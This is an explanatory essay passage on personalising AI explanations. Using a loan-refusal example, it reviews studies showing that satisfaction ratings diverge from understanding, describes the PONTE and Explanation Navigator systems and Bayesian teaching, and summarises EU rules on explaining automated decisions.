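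| Feature | Effect on Marta's score |
|---|---|
| Income | −20 |
| Postcode | −15 |
| Debt | −3 |

Marta can't easily move house, so the lender sends her an "actionable" explanation that leaves out her postcode. The lender tells her that her income and debts lowered her score, and that earning more and owing less would raise it. Both statements are true, but Marta will probably conclude that her debts matter a good deal and that she would get the loan if she fixed both problems. Bringing her debts down to the typical level would add only 3 points. If she also raised her income to the typical level, she would have 55 points and the lender would still refuse her. She also never learns that her postcode counted, which may be the part of the decision she has most reason to challenge.

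Even a faithfulness test might miss this. If the lender added the figures for income and debt to the letter, an infidelity test that changed only those two features would show the score moving exactly as the letter implied.

Simplifying can mislead too, when the easier wording has a different meaning. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman, 2025) proposes a system that explains a teaching program's decisions to students. In the paper's example, a SHAP value of −0.3 for algebraic expressions becomes a friendly message telling the student that they spent extra time on the last two algebra problems and will therefore get more practice. A SHAP value measures how much an input contributed to a model's output, not how long a student spent on a problem. The message might be true, but the number doesn't support it. Mosleh and colleagues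 list faithfulness as an open question and plan to have experts review the messages.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If the lender tries several versions of the letter and keeps the one that applicants rate highest, the letter may stop mentioning the postcode because applicants prefer reasons they can act on. Readers also add their own inferences. Most people would assume that debt mattered because the lender mentioned it, though Marta's letter doesn't state that debt was an important reason or that income and debt were the only ones.

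### Satisfaction without understanding

Early research on recommendations suggested that personalising an explanation may not help people decide. In *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, Tintarev and Masthoff found that personalised explanations of film recommendations were not significantly more effective than general ones or a simple baseline, though all three did surprisingly well. In a later paper, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, they point out that the aims of an explanation can be incompatible and examine the trade-off between satisfying people and helping them make good decisions. Across four experiments with films and cameras, personalising made explanations less effective, although it may have made people more satisfied.

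*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared satisfaction and learning more directly. Its 189 participants chose the best age for invented Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer, with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, depending on their group. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that claiming at 70 brings the most benefit in the long run. The useful one was that this person has a long lifespan, so claiming later pays off through higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

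| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had received empty ones. Their errors were also smaller than those of people who had received no explanations, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with no explanations.

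Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Individual users' satisfaction also had almost no relation to how well they did on the test. A designer who compared the two versions by user satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the useful one.

In the pension study, people with empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people with none. This doesn't support the claim in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), based on an earlier chess experiment, that people like any explanation better than none. Satisfaction seems to be a poor measure of what people have learned, much as preference alone was a poor guide for the car in Silva and colleagues' study.

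### What readers add to an easy explanation

Making an explanation easier to understand can also make its limits harder to see. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether the first statement was true, but not the second.

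A bar chart of feature importance, for instance, shows that a model relies heavily on blood glucose and body mass index, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many participants thought the chart showed the direction of the effect as well.

On the statements that the explanations did settle, people were right 85% of the time with a map of how two features affected the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the full structure of the model. When nobody could settle a statement, people recognised this most often with the counterfactual, but only 39% of the time. They did significantly worse with the map and the bar chart, the two explanations they had understood best.

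Each kind of explanation had its own statements, so some of these differences may come from the wording. But understanding an explanation didn't protect people from reading too much into it. Participants who did well on the first kind of statement did not do significantly better on the second. Those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits, so asking Marta how sure she is wouldn't reveal the problem.

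### A faithful explanation that nobody can use

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving everyone the explainer's full output, without adapting it, also fails. It describes a dilemma in which an explanation may be faithful but mean nothing to the people who need it, or make sense to them but have no secure connection to what the model did. The paper also warns that relying on faithfulness alone is dangerous because it can give people a false sense that they understand.

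One example is a system that detects fake product reviews. Researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, and heard about signs such as contradictions, exaggerated praise and a lack of criticism. They then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its decisions in those terms. For comparison, they used another classifier with an explainer that coloured the words that most influenced its decisions. In six rounds, 166 people compared the two explanations. They strongly preferred ChatGPT's written explanations, by an average of 1.3 for both satisfaction and understandability on a scale from −2 to 2, and many found the coloured words arbitrary.

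The criticism of unusable explanations is fair, and Marta's heat map is a clear example. But the experiment can't show that the sentences gave people a better understanding of the system. Naveed and colleagues designed the instructions to match how people reason about reviews, not to reproduce the classifier's logic, and they didn't test whether the explanations were faithful. ChatGPT had also labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study can't show whether a convincing explanation would lead people to accept a wrong label.

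The ratings are also hard to interpret. Satisfaction scores correlated with understandability scores at 0.99, and trust scores with decision support scores at 0.96. People were probably answering these different questions according to how much they liked the explanation overall.

Naveed and colleagues propose "double accountability", which would require an explanation to be faithful to the model's decision and usable by people judging the case in front of them. Marta's letter would fail the first requirement, and a table of SHAP values read aloud might fail the second.

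### Fixing the facts and varying the style

A designer can try to satisfy both requirements by separating the content of an explanation from its style. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe a system that takes its facts from an explainer and lets a language model change only how it presents them. The facts include SHAP values and a counterfactual. The user model is a list of four numbers between 0 and 1:

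- **Technicality** runs from plain language to exact figures and specialist terms.
- **Verbosity** runs from a few short statements to long connected prose.
- **Depth** runs from separate facts about each feature to an account of how they interact.
- **Actionability** runs from describing the decision to recommending steps that would change it.

The numbers start from a typical profile for the person's role, such as patient or clinician. After each explanation, the person can comment in ordinary language, and a language model translates the comment into four changes, Δ, each between −1 and 1. PONTE then updates the user model s:

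sₜ₊₁ = clip(sₜ + 0.2Δₜ)

The function "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose all four numbers start at 0.5 and Marta asks for something shorter that tells her what to do. If the language model translates this as −1 for verbosity and +1 for actionability, verbosity falls to 0.3 and actionability rises to 0.7. After two more such comments, they reach 0 and 1 and stop there.

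Before the user sees an explanation, it has to pass three checks:

1. A program compares every number in the text with the explainer's output and allows only a small tolerance. To make this possible, the language model has to tag each number.
2. The program checks that the text mentions every feature that the counterfactual changes. Vineis and colleagues call this completeness.
3. A language model scores the style, which must be close enough to the four numbers in the user model.

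If the text fails, PONTE returns a list of the problems to the language model, which tries again up to ten times.

Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on predictions of diabetes and loan defaults, using two language models to write the text. The table shows the share of explanations that passed two of the checks, with a single attempt and with the full system.

| Predictions and language model | Completeness, one attempt | Completeness, PONTE | Style, one attempt | Style, PONTE |
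|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi K2.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Loans, Kimi K2.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Loans, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The numbers in the text were correct in 96% to 99% of single attempts and in all of PONTE's explanations. So in single attempts, the language models left out a feature more often than they got a number wrong.

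PONTE was almost bound to score higher, because it revises a text until it passes the same checks that produce the scores. The small number of attempts it needed is more informative. Successful runs averaged fewer than two rounds of refinement, and only 1% to 5% of runs failed.

Seventeen people then judged the style of the explanations while playing a patient, clinician, loan applicant or bank officer. Their judgements matched the intended style fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 out of a possible 1. They recognised technicality best (0.86) and depth worst (0.69). Most also found the explanations clear and satisfactory. Nobody tested whether participants could predict what the model would do, and the pension study gives good reason not to treat satisfaction as a substitute for that test.

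### What the checks would let through

PONTE compares the text with the explainer's output, not with the model. Vineis and colleagues explicitly assume that the explainer is reliable. Suppose that people in Marta's postcode tend to have low incomes, and the explainer wrongly credits some of the postcode's effect to income. PONTE's text would match the explainer and repeat the error, whatever style she preferred. A developer would still need infidelity or prediction tests to find the error.

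Marta's misleading letter might also pass. Lenders often want counterfactuals that change only what an applicant can change. If the lender set up the explainer that way, the counterfactual would change income and debt but not the postcode. A letter that left out the postcode would then count as complete, and every number in it would be correct.

A stricter check could use the size of each effect, for example by requiring the text to mention every feature responsible for at least a tenth of the total. Marta's postcode accounts for 15 of the 38 missing points, or 39%, so the letter would have to include it. Her debts account for only 8%, so the letter could leave them out or describe them as a minor factor. This rule wouldn't cover a case where twenty small effects together decided the outcome.

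PONTE can also support its explanations with passages from medical or financial literature. This makes the language model less likely to invent medical or financial claims, but an accurate passage can still be irrelevant to the decision being explained. For instance, research might show that people with several credit cards default more often. If the lender's model doesn't use the number of cards, that finding doesn't belong in an explanation of why it refused Marta.

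### Correcting what the reader infers

Checking the text can't stop people from reading too much into it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tried to correct readers' inferences through conversation. They first interviewed nine people about three explanations of a decision on a credit-card limit. One was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the prediction for one applicant would change if a single feature changed. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how important its feature had been to the current decision, which the curve doesn't show.

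Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to rely on a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered their questions with the appropriate explanation also left many of their mistakes uncorrected, because it never told them that their earlier inference was wrong.

Explanation Navigator adds that step. It has a written description of what each kind of explanation is for, how it works and what it can't show. When a user asks a question, the system does the following:

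1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It then provides a different explanation that does answer the question.

If Marta asked whether paying off her debts would get her the loan, the system could point out that a list of what lowered her score doesn't show which changes would raise it enough for approval. It could then recalculate her score with lower debts.

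The researchers tested this with 316 people, who saw either feature importance or ICE curves. Some had only the explanation and a short description of it, some could use a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and some had the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The chatbot was then switched off, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised such questions.

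| Condition | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full system also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Part of the gain over the first group may come from practice, since people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, while those without one spent 10. But practice can't explain the gap between the two chatbots, because people spent about the same time with each. People seem to learn the limits of an explanation better when they also see the one that would have answered their question.

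Ratings again did not match understanding. With feature importance, people whose chatbot explained only the limits understood the explanation better than people with no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A system that learned from those ratings would have been rewarded for removing the warnings about limits. Ratings did not drop in this way with the full system, so designers may be able to explain the limits and still satisfy users.

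The system has two weaknesses that would matter for Marta. It corrects a wrong inference only if the user's question reveals it, and someone who feels sure she has understood the letter may not ask anything. It also describes the limits of a type of explanation, not gaps in a particular text, so its notes on feature importance wouldn't tell Marta that somebody had removed the postcode from her list.

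### Choosing examples by what the reader will conclude

Bayesian teaching deals with readers' inferences in advance. It selects examples of the model's behaviour by predicting what a particular reader will conclude from them:

T(x) ∝ R(θ | x) P(x)

Here θ is a true description of the model, and x is an example or a set of examples. R(θ | x) is the probability the reader will assign to θ after seeing x, P(x) is the probability of choosing x before considering the reader, and T(x) is the resulting probability of showing x.

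Suppose Marta is considering two theories, that the lender bases its decisions on income and debt, or that it bases them on income and postcode. The second is closer to the truth, but she gives it a probability of only 0.2 because debt seems more relevant to a loan.

The system could show her a refused applicant with a low income, high debts and a postcode that the model scores badly. Both theories predict that refusal equally well, so she would learn nothing from it. It could instead show her an applicant with the same income and debts as hers who lives in a different postcode and got the loan. If the postcode theory gives that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the debt theory 0.1, her probability for the postcode theory rises to

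(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

A second example of the same kind would raise the first reader's probability for the postcode theory to 0.95. A bank officer who already gave the theory a probability of 0.6 would reach 0.93 after one example. The two readers need different amounts of evidence, but the goal is to lead both to the same true belief, which makes this form of personalisation safer than one that aims for approval.

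Yang, Vong and colleagues applied Bayesian teaching to an image classifier in 2021. Without help, people expected the classifier to agree with their own judgement. Examples selected by Bayesian teaching made them better at predicting what it would do.

The method depends on an accurate estimate of the reader. If Marta suspects that the other applicant knew someone at the bank, the example will teach her much less than the calculation predicts. The ideal teacher in Zhu and colleagues' work likewise has to know how its pupil learns. Someone also has to supply the true description θ, which is often unavailable for a large neural network. A lender would need permission to show one customer's details to another, or would have to invent applicants and run the model on them.

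### Changing the model to suit the explanation

If the true explanation is too complicated for a reader, a developer can also change the model so that a simpler explanation becomes true. Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts whether applicants will repay in 84% of cases, and a version that ignores postcodes does so in 83%. If the lender switched to the second version, a letter that mentioned only income and debt would leave nothing out.

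Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) personalise an image classifier by having each user repeatedly rate its explanations while an algorithm searches for settings that do well on both accuracy and those ratings. The search produces a range of versions whose ratings can't improve without some loss of accuracy, and the developer can choose among them. In their user study, ratings improved with very little loss of accuracy.

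This could suit Marta's household app, where a different classifier for each person does no harm. It wouldn't suit a lender, because two applicants with the same finances could then get different decisions depending on which explanations they liked.

The ratings also bring back the problem of approval, because people rate whether an explanation looks right. The search will therefore favour classifiers whose heat maps fall on the kettle. This is an improvement if the explainer is faithful, because the classifier has then stopped relying on the tiles. With an unfaithful explainer, the search may find a classifier that still relies on the tiles but produces better-looking heat maps.

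### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* noted that it was unclear what "meaningful" meant. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile-phone company to refuse a customer a contract.

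The court held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must describe the procedure the firm actually applied. Sending a complex formula isn't enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

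The judgment therefore requires explanations to be both intelligible and faithful. Marta's letter would probably not meet this standard, because it doesn't reveal that the lender used her postcode. A counterfactual limited to income and debt would have the same fault, even though it resembles the kind of information the court suggested.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article would apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so a lender has to check the amended timetable as well as the original text.

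### Different readers of the same decision

Suppose Marta meets the bank officer to discuss the refusal. She has the letter about income and debt, and the officer has the table with all three effects. If they were asked whether the model would approve her with a typical income and typical debts, Marta would probably say yes, while the officer, who can add up the points, would say no. Both have read true statements about the same decision, but they disagree about what the model would do.

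No method yet guarantees that readers given differently worded explanations will end up with correct and compatible beliefs. PONTE checks every version against the same explainer output, so two versions shouldn't give clearly different values for the same number, but each can leave out something different. The Explanation Navigator study tested what people had understood, but it didn't adapt the explanations to individual readers or check whether readers agreed with each other. Bayesian teaching leads everyone towards the same belief only if its estimate of each reader is accurate.

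A developer can at least test for the problem by giving each reader their own version of the explanation, then asking them all the same questions about what the model would do in other cases. The developer would compare the answers with the model's real output and with each other, since average accuracy alone could hide serious disagreement. If Marta and the officer each answered 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they could still disagree on as many as 40% of them.
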